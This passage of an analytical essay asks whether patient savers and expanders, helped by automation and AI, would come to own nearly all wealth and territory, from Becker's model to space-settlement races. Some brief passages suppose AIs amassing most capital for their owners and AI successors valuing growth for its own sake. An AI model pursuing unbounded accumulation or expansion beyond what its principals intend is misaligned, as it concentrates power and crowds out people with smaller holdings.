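Trammell and Patel built their case on the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which he argued that inequality keeps growing unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy redistribution interrupt it. They thought he was wrong about the past because extra tools add little without extra workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. They cited a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports the view that capital has not easily replaced labour in the American economy. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also stayed between 20 and 40 percent for most of the period with good data.

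If robots could build, run and repair other robots, the return on them need not fall as they multiply, because another robot would still be useful without a worker to operate it. Owners would then receive nearly all income.

This changes Becker's result, in which Nadia ends up with a wage but no capital. If the return never falls to her discount rate, she never has a reason to run her savings down to zero. As in the earlier calculations with a fixed return, she gets richer forever while her share of the total shrinks toward zero. She earns no wage in the automated economy, so all her income comes from capital.

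People who own nothing when wages disappear are in real danger. Trammell and Patel estimated that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. A household that had followed Becker's logic and spent its savings because it could rely on its pay would then have neither. The households in Becker's model would foresee this and save, but real households may not.

People who own assets may still lose ground if those assets don't benefit from automation. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel saw little reason for automation to make an ordinary house more productive. Company shares would gain, but the wealthiest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of publicly traded stock and the bottom half hold 1 percent. Ingrid's cottage would still suit her perfectly, but its value would not grow as Conrad's portfolio would.

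Trammell and Patel put rough numbers on the result using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly all the income. The coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggested that after full automation, the coefficient might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If some people kept saving more than others, it would continue to rise toward 1.

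Patience would be only one of the future owners' advantages. They would also be the people who start out richest, take the right amount of risk, and can bind themselves and their heirs to a saving plan. In Mitra and Sorger's model, patience eventually outweighs inherited wealth, but it may not if large investors permanently earn higher returns than small ones.

### Does the return have to stay high forever?

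Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objected that Trammell and Patel had jumped to an extreme case. Labour's share of income can rise or fall a lot without reaching zero. It reaches zero only if machines replace workers perfectly in every task, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour without limit. Capital can keep growing like that only if its return always covers depreciation plus the 3 to 5 percent that Albrecht thought savers might require for waiting, however much capital there already is. Scarce land or energy could push the return below that level.

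Rapid progress could break it too, because new AI makes old AI obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cited an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30 percent of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. An ordinary saver would want to own a chip only if it earned at least about 33 to 35 percent of its value each year. Albrecht therefore took seriously a middle case in which capital's share rises to perhaps 60 or 70 percent and stops there.

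That would be much better for people who live on wages. If labour kept 30 percent of output, the impatient half in the earlier example would receive 15 percent of output instead of 2.5 percent. But they would still lose their capital. Albrecht assumed that all savers were equally patient because he was studying how income divides between workers and owners. If their patience differs, the return falls until it reaches the discount rate of the most patient savers, and everybody else runs down their savings, as in Becker's model. Conrad would also accept a return of less than 3 to 5 percent for waiting, so capital would keep accumulating after ordinary savers had stopped adding to theirs.

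In a note added after publication, Trammell and Patel explained that "full automation" meant machines could produce everything people value, or a close substitute, and capital was abundant. People might still work and even earn very high wages, which narrows the disagreement. A high wage gives Nadia a good life in either account, but it is a shrinking share of income if capital grows without limit.

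Growth that depends on land and energy probably has to stop at some point. Natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income today, and Trammell and Patel expected this share to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories ever filled the world. Becker's mechanism would then apply to land. An acre that yields $1,000 a year forever is worth $100,000 to someone with a discount rate of 1 percent but only $25,000 to someone with a rate of 4 percent. Nadia would sell her land to Conrad at any price in between and soon spend the money.

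### Whose property, and for how long?

The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepted that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but found several of them implausible. One is that governments will respect private property indefinitely, even ownership of galaxies. A patient accumulator depends on this more than anyone, because he may wait centuries to use what he owns.

Insecure property does not automatically help the impatient, though. If everyone faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, all their effective discount rates rise by about one percentage point, and the gap between Nadia and Conrad stays the same. That gap closes only if the risk falls mainly on large fortunes. If Conrad faced an extra three-point risk of confiscation, he would have no more reason to save than Nadia has.

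Zvi also doubted that humans would remain the main owners. He argued that if AIs could hold property, those instructed to seek the highest returns would end up with most of the capital, even if nobody took anything from a human. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay, crediting Beren Millidge, argued that rapid change creates new forms of capital that ordinary investors cannot buy through a broad fund, and that AIs would know about them first.

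Aligned AI weakens both arguments, because Nadia's AI would look for the same opportunities on her behalf and whatever it gained would be hers to spend. It does not weaken the logic of Becker's model. An AI whose user has told it to reinvest everything and pay out nothing behaves like the most patient household in the economy. In Mitra and Sorger's theorem, one such household is enough to take over the whole capital stock.

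## Does patience win outside the models?

Mitra and Sorger's theorem assumes that households live forever and never change their preferences, but real people die, and their children often have different preferences. In 2013, six years before he wrote about strategy-stealing, Christiano argued that patience would win anyway, and he thought this was good.

He was replying to a common fear that evolution rewards selfishness, so a more competitive future will contain less kindness. "What natural selection selects for is patience," he wrote. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. Like Carlsmith's utilitarian and paperclip maximiser, both must first gather resources, so neither has an advantage over the other. But both have an advantage over someone who cares only about the next few years.

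Christiano described three ways that patient people gain influence. In finance, patient investors eventually accumulate much of the wealth, as in the Ramsey conjecture. In families, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, so later generations contain more of their descendants. In government, people who care what the state looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape that instead of to win today. Christiano concluded that preferences like Nadia's, about what happens to oneself in the near term, would eventually have little influence over society. He called this one of the most solid features of an uncertain future, though he allowed that something might block the process indefinitely.

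Patience alone is not enough to gain influence, however. Ingrid may care a great deal about how her valley looks in a thousand years, but if she wants and acquires nothing outside it, her influence does not compound. Christiano's argument favours people who care about the distant future and also accumulate resources to shape it.

### Why patience has not won already

Nothing in history looks much like a takeover by patient accumulators. One reason, according to Christiano, is that animals, including humans, rarely plan backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives to eat, fight and multiply. Evolution could not produce creatures that expand as a means to something else, so it favoured those that expand by instinct. Christiano saw the same pattern in organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake grow aggressively, while those that want growth only as a means find it hard to grow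 without compromising their purpose.

The other reason is that children often don't share their parents' values. A couple who care about the year 3000 can have eight children, none of whom shares that concern. Foundations have a similar problem, because they can grow only by hiring staff, who bring the values of the population they come from. Over the decades, the foundation drifts towards those values.

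Christiano expected machine intelligence to remove both obstacles. An AI could plan backwards from a goal centuries away and expand only because expansion serves that goal. Its makers could also choose the values of its successors directly, so selection could act on values instead of on whatever traits pass from parent to child. Conrad would no longer need patient grandchildren, because his AI could keep reinvesting and build later AIs that did the same.

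The first obstacle would disappear for anyone with a capable AI, but the second would disappear only if Conrad's AI kept following his wishes after his death instead of serving his heirs. That depends partly on law, and on whether a dead person can still be an AI's principal.

### A model with three groups

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tested Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, which biologists use to track competing strategies in a population:

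d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population in group *i*, *f*ᵢ is the group's propagation rate (how fast it multiplies through births or converts), and *f̄* is the average rate across the population. A group's share grows when its rate is above average and shrinks when it is below. Crawford first counted every person as equally influential and later weighted people by their influence.

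With only two groups, the ratio of their sizes changes exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates. The arithmetic is the same as for Nadia's and Conrad's savings, so a group that starts at 1 percent of the population and has a growth rate 10 percent higher per decade again needs about 460 years to reach half.

Crawford wrote that a 10 percent higher rate takes a group from 1 to 5 percent of the population within 7 steps, but his equation gives about 16.5. The odds have to rise from 1/99 to 1/19, a factor of about 5.2, and the natural logarithm of 5.2, about 1.65, divided by 0.1 is about 16.5. Seven steps would require an advantage of about 24 percent. His figures for a 50 percent advantage are right, so the error does not undermine his argument, but it makes a 10 percent advantage appear to work more than twice as fast as it does.

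Crawford's main objection was that some people who care about the distant future have values Christiano wouldn't like. Religious and political fanatics, for example, may care about it intensely. He ran the model with three groups. Aligned longtermists, whose values roughly match Christiano's ("aligned" has nothing to do with AI here), start at 1 percent with a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2 percent with a rate of 1.8. Everyone else cares mostly about the short term and has a rate of 1. The table shows the results of running his equation forward, and its last column gives the short-termists' share when there are no fanatics.

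| Step | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Short-termists | Short-termists without fanatics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 99% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% | 89% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% | 20% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% | 0.4% |

The aligned longtermists peak at just over 20 percent and then decline, although they never stop multiplying. This result worried Crawford because Christiano's optimism requires people like him to win. For Nadia, the last two columns matter more. They show that the short-term majority vanishes whichever patient group wins, and that fanatics only make this happen sooner. She may still care who wins, since a fanatic might forbid her way of life while a kinder winner would leave her alone.

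Crawford thought it implausible that one fanatical group would outgrow everyone else forever. In another run, aligned longtermists start at 5 percent of the population with a constant growth rate of 1.5. The rest belong to fanatical groups that take turns growing at a rate of 2, while the others have a rate of 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the aligned longtermists, yet the aligned longtermists can end up outnumbering them all. With ten such groups, each averages a rate of 0.92 over a full cycle. A movement that surges in a crisis and shrinks afterwards can therefore lose to one that grows steadily.

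The results of these runs depend on advantages that last. Crawford's proof that short-termists approach zero in the two-group case assumes that the other group multiplies faster at every step. If its advantage started at 50 percent but halved with each step, a group that began at 1 percent would never get much past 2 percent. The advantage could also shrink because the group succeeds. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compared it to coalition politics, where everyone else unites against whoever is taking over. If the patient group's advantage fell steadily to zero as it grew to half the population, the two groups would settle at equal shares. Crawford himself considered the rates nearly impossible to estimate once influence counts as well as numbers, so the model can be used to work out the effects of a lasting advantage, but not to determine whether any group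 has one.

### Could short-termists keep more influence anyway?

Even without fanatics, Crawford doubted that longtermists would gain influence relative to short-termists. He thought longtermists had stronger reasons to avoid steps that are far-reaching, risky or hard to reverse, because they are more sensitive to the scale of what could go wrong and more aware that they cannot predict the consequences. He also thought they were more aware that they might reject their present values after more thought. Someone with short-term goals has fewer such worries, and may reshape institutions for her own benefit without thinking about the next century. Crawford's example was Donald Trump, whom he considered probably a short-termist, and whose withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-run effects.

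The example shows that short-term people can change the distant future, but not that they can get what they want from it. A factory owner who poisons a river may do damage that lasts for centuries, but this does nothing to advance her values. Caution about radical steps also doesn't keep anyone from saving. Conrad can refuse to take risks with the fate of the world and still reinvest his dividends every year.

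Crawford's point is stronger when short-termists already hold power. A majority that wants money for pensions today might tax large fortunes heavily, and the tax could outlast the people who voted for it. This would slow Conrad down even though the voters weren't thinking about the year 3000. If the majority also made the tax very hard to repeal, the contest for influence could be settled before Conrad's patience gave him a decisive advantage.

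Aligned AI would probably weaken longtermists' reasons for hesitation. Two of Crawford's three reasons concern things they do not know, and a good AI adviser could help them predict consequences and think through their values. The AI could also advise short-termists, but they hesitate less to begin with.

### Patience and wealth in Denmark

If Christiano's finance channel works, patient people should be richer than impatient people of the same age. Epper, Fehr and colleagues checked this in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020) by paying Danes to make choices about money and then looking up their wealth in government records.

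In February 2015 the researchers invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen at age seven, and 3,620 completed the experiment. In a typical choice, a participant had ten blocks of money due in eight weeks and could postpone any number of them for another eight. Each postponed block grew by between 5 and 25 percent, depending on the choice. A person's patience score was the average fraction they postponed over five such choices. Participants were paid real money, 245 kroner (about $38) on average.

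From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third stayed about 6 to 7 percentiles above the least patient third in the wealth ranking of their age group. People with the highest patience score ranked 11.4 percentiles above those with the lowest. The difference was still 8.5 percentiles after Epper and colleagues controlled for 70 variables, including education, income, school grades and parents' wealth. Without these controls, the difference in wealth was about 215,000 kroner, or half the median participant's wealth.

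Wealth might make people patient instead of the other way round, since a rich person can more easily wait for a payment. To test this, Epper and colleagues used a 1973 survey in which 2,548 Danes aged 18 to 21 chose between hypothetical jobs. One paid an average salary from the start, and another paid very little for four years and a lot afterwards. About three decades later, those who had preferred the late payoff ranked 7 to 8 percentiles higher in wealth than those who had preferred the steady salary. Controlling for education, income and early wealth reduced the 2001 difference from 7.7 to 3.2 percentiles. Young people's patience therefore predicts wealth they do not yet have, although schooling and careers explain some of the link.

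This is good evidence that patience helps people get richer, but the effect is modest. On its own, the patience score accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in people's wealth ranks. People whose parents were in the richest third ranked 15 percentiles above those whose parents were in the poorest third, about twice the gap for patience. The participants were also at most about 42 years old, so their patience had had little time to affect their wealth. A small effect after twenty years could become large after two hundred if patience persisted within a family, but the study did not follow families that long.

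At the bottom of the wealth distribution, among participants whose liquid assets came to less than a month's disposable income, patient people were no richer than impatient ones. Epper and colleagues attribute this to limits on borrowing. Once someone has spent her savings and cannot get a loan, impatience can't make her any poorer. The impatient households in Becker's model end up in the same position.

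The study's estimates can't be used as discount rates in the earlier formulas. Taken literally, the choices imply that people discount the future by between 39 and 51 percent a year on average, far more than economy-wide models of saving require. Epper and colleagues trust the experiment only to rank people by patience, not to measure how patient they are.

Denmark also differs from a world of aligned AI in how patience raises income. The patient Danes started lower in the income ranking than the impatient ones but were about seven percentiles above them by age 40. Schooling accounted for nearly all of that difference. If machines did the work, a degree would no longer bring a higher salary, and patience could raise income only through saving. But impatient Danes would lose the wages they now rely on.

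### Two trusts that ran for two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin began one of the longest experiments in patient saving in response to a parody of his optimism. According to DeLeon (1993), a Philadelphia newspaper columnist, the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour published the parody in 1785. Its hero leaves a small sum that nobody may use until it has earned interest for 500 years. Franklin, who was 79, thanked Mathon de la Cour for the idea and decided to leave £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for 200 years.

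In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*, Greaney (1993) recounted the Boston trust's history for the highest court in Massachusetts. Franklin wanted the managers to lend the money at 5 percent interest to young married craftsmen who were setting up in business. He calculated that the fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works such as bridges and baths, and leave the other £31,000 to earn interest for a second century. He expected it to grow to £4,061,000, which the city and the state could spend as they saw fit.

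The first century went fairly well. In 1893 the managers paid out $322,490, compared with the $444,000 or so Franklin had expected, at his day's exchange rate of about $4.44 to the pound. When the trust ended in 1991, the fund held $4.65 million, about a quarter of the roughly $18 million his forecast implied. Without adjusting for inflation, the fund had still grown more than a thousandfold since 1790, but the American economy had grown many times more than that, so the fund's share of the country's wealth almost certainly fell.

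Part of the reason is that Franklin was less of an accumulator than he seems. By his own arithmetic, the fund would have reached about £17 million if the managers had spent nothing after the first century. Conrad would have kept all of it invested, but Franklin chose to spend about three quarters of the fund halfway through, on projects such as bridges, because he wanted the money to do some good in the meantime.

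The trust did withstand later attempts to change it, which bears on Christiano's third channel. In 1958 Massachusetts passed a law to end it early and give the money to a technical school that the first payout had founded. The court refused because it found that Franklin had meant to make a gift at the end of the second century as well as to help craftsmen. In 1977 legislators proposed to promise the money to Boston University, and the judges advised that this would be unconstitutional. Franklin's terms thus prevailed over living politicians twice, more than 150 years after his death, but that protection ended once the 200 years were over. Nealon (1993), in the *Boston Globe*, reported the court's ruling that the money should go to the city and the state rather than the school. A note that someone later added to a copy of the article records that the legislature then gave it to the school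 after all.

The fund long outlasted the purpose of its loans. The managers made the last loan to a married apprentice around 1886, because few young men were still entering formal apprenticeships. By the end, according to Nealon, the loans were going to medical students. This is close to the drift Christiano expected in foundations, but its main cause was a change in the world rather than in the staff's values. An AI trustee could preserve Franklin's instructions perfectly and still have nobody to lend to. It would have to judge what he would have wanted instead, and an aligned AI that had known him might do that better than a committee a century later.

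Philadelphia followed the same instructions and ended with $2.26 million, less than half of Boston's total. The historian Bruce Yenawine explained to DeLeon that Boston had put most of its money into "a savings company for the rich". Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, mostly for home mortgages in the last fifty years. Yenawine thought this was closer to what Franklin wanted.

The fund that did more of what Franklin asked for ended up smaller, though the final sums also depend on what each city withdrew after the first century. A gap in growth of less than half a percentage point a year over 200 years is enough to account for the difference. If both cities had used equally capable AIs to invest, Philadelphia might have lost less on each mortgage, but the money it lent at low interest to young families would still have earned less than money in Boston's savings company.

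### A community that grows through its children

The Amish are Christian communities in North America that limit their use of technology and travel by horse and buggy. They want a local, family-based life, and their numbers grow without their trying to outcompete anyone. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that their population rose 32 percent in nine years, from 318,390 in 2017 to 421,200 in June 2026. Hardly any of this growth comes from converts. Amish families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of those children join the church as young adults.

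Elizabethtown College estimates that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, but its own figures suggest slower growth. The population would double about every 22 years at the rate since 2017, or about every 28 at last year's rate, when it grew by 10,245. The longer record in Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025) gives a doubling time of just under 21 years. Growth may be slowing, but one year of estimates is weak evidence of that.

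Any of these rates would eventually transform the continent's population if it continued. The Amish are now roughly one in 900 people in the United States and Canada. If they kept up their pace since 2017 while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, they would be half the population in about 220 years. They are unlikely to keep it up that long, because they would need an enormous amount of farmland and the growth would probably change the communities themselves. But they are a real example of the process that Crawford's replicator equation describes, and their growth advantage has already lasted for decades.

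The case also supports Christiano's claim that poor copying holds patient values back. Five children per couple is 2.5 per parent. If 85 percent of them stay in the community, each generation is a little over twice as large as the one before. If only 60 percent stayed, it would be one and a half times as large, and below 40 percent the community would shrink. Growth therefore depends about as much on keeping children as on having them, though this calculation leaves out early deaths and people who never have children.

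The Amish fit the other half of his argument less well. He expected people to have more children because they care about the future and want to influence it. The Elizabethtown profile attributes Amish growth to family size and retention, and neither requires concern for the distant future. Parents who love large families, and whose children stay close to home, would increase their share of the population just as much. This kind of selection favours any trait that helps a group grow and last, including but not limited to patience.

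Amish growth also depends on finding new places to live. Over the past year the Amish founded 43 new settlements, and none dissolved. Families move for reasons such as affordable farmland, rural isolation and church disputes. Even if each family wants only a farm near its relatives, the community needs more land every year. Ingrid's valley would have the same problem if each of her neighbours had five children who wanted to stay.

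None of this happened in a world where AIs do most of the work. In today's economy, a larger population brings more votes, workers and income. If machines replaced those workers, each additional child would still bring a vote but might no longer bring a wage, so a community could grow quickly while its share of wealth collapsed. Its children would also need about twenty years to grow up, and a sizeable minority might leave. Conrad's AI could copy itself as soon as he bought the chips to run it on. Even without copying, his fortune would double about every 14 years at a 5 percent return, faster than the Amish population does now, and in less than two years at 50 percent.

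## Can people who do not want to expand keep what they have?

Unlike the Amish, who need more farmland every year because their numbers grow, Ingrid wants only one valley. She may not even notice if Conrad's fortune doubles every two years, but she worries about whether she can keep the valley once he owns nearly everything else. The most developed arguments about this are about settling space, where there is far more to take than on Earth and no government to stop anyone from taking it.

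People who dislike conquest don't all want the same thing. Someone who hopes for galaxies full of happy people wants to use resources peacefully in the end, but she can race for them as hard as any conqueror. Ingrid's neighbour can't do the same, because she thinks it is wrong to spread across untouched land. Ingrid doesn't object to the race, but she has no use for what probes would find among the stars, except perhaps to protect the valley.

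### Expand first, live well later

In 2012, Carl Shulman argued for joining the race to expand. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians would fall behind if they stopped to build along the way, but they can put that off. Shulman thought that if they spread at nearly full speed until they reached the farthest galaxies they could, and only then turned to creating good lives, they would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts.

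The Eudaimonians' only handicap against the Locusts is the weight of some extra instructions. Both civilisations would send self-replicating probes, which land, build copies from local material and launch them onward. Each probe needs an AI, star maps and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to create good lives eventually, or to obey later orders, might add one part in a billion to this data. Fuel, shielding and factories would far outweigh the data, so Shulman guessed that the instruction might slow a probe by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, far less than the differences that chance collisions and uneven gaps between stars would cause.

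A more detailed probe design supports his guess. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a probe with a 30-gram self-copying part and a top speed of 99 percent of the speed of light. At DNA's storage density, 100 gigabytes of instructions would weigh about a billionth of a gram. With the same launch energy, that extra weight would slow the probe by about half a part in a trillion.

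The expansion of the universe limits how much this handicap matters, because distant galaxies recede too fast for anyone to catch. If space and free galaxies went on long enough, the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians and take practically everything. But if the two civilisations start 10 light years apart, the Eudaimonians fall a further 10 light years behind only after 10 trillion light years of travel. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives the greatest distance that anything leaving today can cover as about 16.6 billion light years, roughly 600 times less.

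A civilisation that delays its launch by a year to decide what it values falls a light year behind, a hundred times as far as the instructions set it back in Shulman's example. The delay would hardly matter without rivals, since only about three galaxies a year drift out of reach, but it might otherwise decide who gets the nearest stars. The Eudaimonians can avoid most of this loss by launching first and sending their orders later, which is a clear example of flexible influence.

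A commenter on Shulman's post asked who would pay for probes that make strangers happy in the distant future, when plain replicators are easier to build. Shulman answered that the first launches need a huge effort, and few people would rally behind a plan to fill the universe with Locusts. The commenter also worried that copying errors would produce probes that no longer served their purpose and spread faster as a result. Shulman had argued that computers can compare copies and correct errors, which makes harmful mutations far rarer than in living things. Finally, the commenter thought the probes themselves might suffer. Shulman replied that they would be mostly fuel and machinery, with little room for computation, and the commenter conceded that he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic.

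Shulman's two civilisations also start out equal, and the argument is much weaker if they don't. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) considers two groups that leave the same place at the same time, each aware of what the other is doing. The richer group can send a probe to every target the poorer group has chosen and use its extra energy to make that probe faster, so it arrives first everywhere. If the poorer group saves its energy for a few favourite targets, the richer group can see this and do the same.

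The poorer group might still have a chance if it launched in secret, or if collisions with dust imposed a top speed that both groups could reach. At that speed, the richer group could send more probes but couldn't get a head start, so it would be more likely to win but not certain to. If there is no such limit, a modest disadvantage in wealth on launch day could leave a group with no share of the universe at all. People who plan to spend now and catch up later may then be too late.

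### What a long race does to the racers

In a comment on Shulman's post, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that patient settlers could keep a large fraction of the universe, provided they controlled a large fraction of the first wave. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it should be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it.

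In Hanson's own model, from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), self-control gradually disappears from the front of the wave. He assumed that settlers move in many hops from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each goes to whoever lands first. Settlers differ in what they want, or their descendants come to differ, and no central authority controls them.

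The main equation gives the number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found at the front:

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*).

*R* is the amount of resources the colony has for launches, *C* is the amount it needs for one more seed (a probe that can start a colony), and *A* is the number of seeds it must send for one to survive the trip. *R* is smaller if the colony launches early, and *A* is larger if it sends its seeds farther.

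1. Suppose *G* is above 1 at the front. Some colonists could then launch a little earlier, or aim a little farther, without dying out.
2. Those who do so pull ahead, and their descendants become the new front.
3. The same thing keeps happening until *G* has fallen to 1, where any further hurry would make the line die out.

At that point a colony might launch a trillion seeds, of which one on average would found a new colony, and have nothing left over for living well. Even a colony that built better seeds would do so to get ahead of the others. If the risk per mile is constant, a million seeds that are twice as hardy would found as many colonies on average as a trillion plain ones.

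The result complicates Christiano's claim that selection favours patience. In Hanson's model, settlers are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the wave of settlement, but they care less about anything that falls behind it, including the places they have just used. Selection on a frontier therefore favours people who plan very far ahead but will still ruin the places they pass through.

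Conditions behind the front matter more for Ingrid, because most of the settled universe would eventually be there. In the 1998 model, stragglers keep their ancestors' tastes and hurry after the wave, leaving wreckage and a few resources that would take too long to exploit. Hanson compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) later described a livelier outcome, in which colonists can stay competitive for a long time while leaving a tiny fraction of their resources to people who settle down. If even a few colonists do this, the settlers can fill the empty oases around them and then hold off newcomers. Competition at the front selects only weakly against this habit, so the settlers' way of life could be almost anything. This is close to Shulman's plan, but it benefits people whose ancestors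 raced at the front, not those who never left home.

The disagreement between Hanson and Shulman depends largely on how far a seed can travel in one voyage. Hanson assumed that none can reliably cross a million light years, so settlers need many generations, and selection can act on each one. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that probes could fly directly from our solar system to distant galaxies, which would mean few generations and little time for values to change.

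Sandberg also calculated that launching fast probes need not use up much of the universe. Raising a probe's kinetic energy a hundred-million-fold requires material from a region only 464 times as wide, which is still small compared with the reachable universe. But he warned that distant settlers could waste a great deal if they lost contact before agreeing on good rules. Hanson claimed only that his assumptions had at least a 5 percent chance of fitting at least 5 percent of our descendants.

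### Growth for its own sake

In Shulman's story, the Locusts have little advantage because the Eudaimonians copy everything they do except the ending. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith described a case in which copying would mean giving up much more. Suppose an expander arrives in a new galaxy and can reach the next one 1 percent faster by burning everything in the first. A paperclip maximiser would refuse because it wants to make the galaxy into paperclips, and so would someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people. A locust-like agent would accept because it only wants to grow and consume resources.

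The number of galaxies within reach grows roughly with the cube of speed, so an expander with no rivals would gain about 3 percent more galaxies by going 1 percent faster. It would not willingly burn more than about 3 percent of its galaxies for that extra speed. A locust has no such limit on what it will burn. Its rivals may lose the race unless they match its speed by burning what they wanted to keep.

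Shulman expected this problem to shrink as the universe filled up. Early on, the Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed too, because this would let them create more good lives overall. They could stop once few galaxies were left to claim. The most distant galaxies would survive, because only locusts would have a reason to burn the last one.

A paperclip maximiser and an agent that wants more happy people would both gain from a treaty to slow their expansion, as rivals in an arms race would, because racing burns resources they could use for their own goals. A locust, meaning an agent that values expansion itself, would lose by signing because it doesn't regard those resources as wasted. It might leave a well-defended territory alone if conquering it would slow its growth, but the territory would then be safe only while its defences stayed strong.

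Conrad differs from a locust because he is saving his money for a purpose, though he has not chosen it yet. But Carlsmith thought competition pushes agents toward valuing power and growth for their own sake, since agents with those values never stop accumulating in order to use what they have. If Conrad never decides what his fortune is for, and his AI's successors treat growth as the goal, he will no longer differ from a locust.

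Carlsmith admitted that the example was slightly unfair, because he could search all possible values for ones that beat his own. Nobody has shown that such values would arise or become powerful. He also doubted that a locust world would necessarily be empty. Its inhabitants would need great intelligence and might be conscious, and he thought such a world might mix good and bad, as nature does today. Ingrid would still have lost her valley.

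### One galaxy in four billion

A community's share can become very small even if it loses none of its holdings. Suppose it keeps the entire Milky Way and never leaves. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that probes launched from our solar system could reach about 116 million galaxies at 50 percent of the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent, and 4.13 billion at 99 percent.

If the community holds the whole Milky Way, it has everything anyone held before the launches. Once others settle all the other galaxies within reach at the highest speed, its share falls to about one four-billionth, though it still has every star it had before. If it keeps only one of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars, its share is about one part in a billion trillion.

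The expanders need not take much from home to get started. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, the launches would use about as much energy as the sun gives off in six hours. That sounds harmless to Ingrid. Her neighbour might still object, because their plan involves taking a planet apart, and she also objects to what happens where the expanders arrive.

The neighbour's objection may also rest on fear. Phil Torres argued in Nautilus, using ideas from evolutionary biology and international relations, that settling space could make human extinction more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, called his picture of conflict "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warned that such arguments might delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. If Torres is right, someone who stays home while others expand still faces the risk those others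 create, and has far fewer resources to meet it.

With so small a share, Ingrid would depend on her defences, on someone enforcing her property rights, or on the expanders' lack of interest in her.

### Can a small holder defend itself?

Hanson thought defence would usually win in space, because travel between stars takes so many resources that an invader would use more to conquer a moderately developed colony than it could gain. Sandberg added that settlers who can turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy their resources before an invader seized them. If they did, the invader would gain nothing from the attack.

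Both arguments apply better to developed, defended territory than to territory left wild. Hanson's defenders have already developed their oasis and have factories and sensors to protect it. If Ingrid's neighbour keeps the Milky Way wild, most of its stars are undefended, and anyone could settle there and build defences. The neighbour could put robot wardens at every star, but that would require the expansion across the galaxy that she wants to avoid.

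The scorched-earth threat is also less believable when it comes from someone who loves the land. Conrad could burn one star system to save the rest, but if Ingrid burned her valley, she would be doing what she feared the invader would do. She might still burn it if the invader would certainly destroy it anyway, but a clever invader would offer to spare half of it if she surrendered.

Shulman granted that the need for defence could spoil very slow plans, such as drawing on a star's energy over trillions of years. Settlers in danger could still get something from their resources by using them up quickly. Ingrid can't do the same, because she wants her valley to last.

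A defensive advantage also protects Ingrid only from some enemies. Suppose an attacker must use up a million galaxies' worth of resources to conquer one defended galaxy. An attacker who wants resources will leave it alone, however rich he is. But an attacker who owns 4.13 billion galaxies and hates the defenders could conquer it with about 0.02 percent of his resources. Sandberg's argument has the same limit, since he noted that attacking might be rational for an invader who wants something other than resources. As Ingrid's share shrinks, more and more people will have enough resources to attack her for reasons other than profit.

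Carlsmith was wary of assuming that defence wins. He said that people often told him confidently that it does, and their certainty surprised him. If they are wrong, locusts would start an arms race that no treaty could stop, because they would enjoy building the weapons.

A commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage in most respects. Distances in space are huge, so whoever arrives first can protect a place with a small part of its resources unless an attacker commits far more. The commenter gave two ways this advantage could fail. The most efficient structures in space may be easy targets because they are too large to dodge. There might also be a way to set off a destructive chain reaction. The most extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would destroy everything it reached.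 The commenter thought there was maybe a 40 percent chance that someone in our universe could cause it.

These percentages are one person's guesses about weapons nobody has built, and that person mainly wanted to know how much of the universe's value would survive. A one-in-five chance that defence fails may be tolerable to someone who cares about billions of galaxies and expects to keep most of them on average. It may be less tolerable to Ingrid, who has only one valley and would either keep it or lose it.

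### Courts at home and strangers far away

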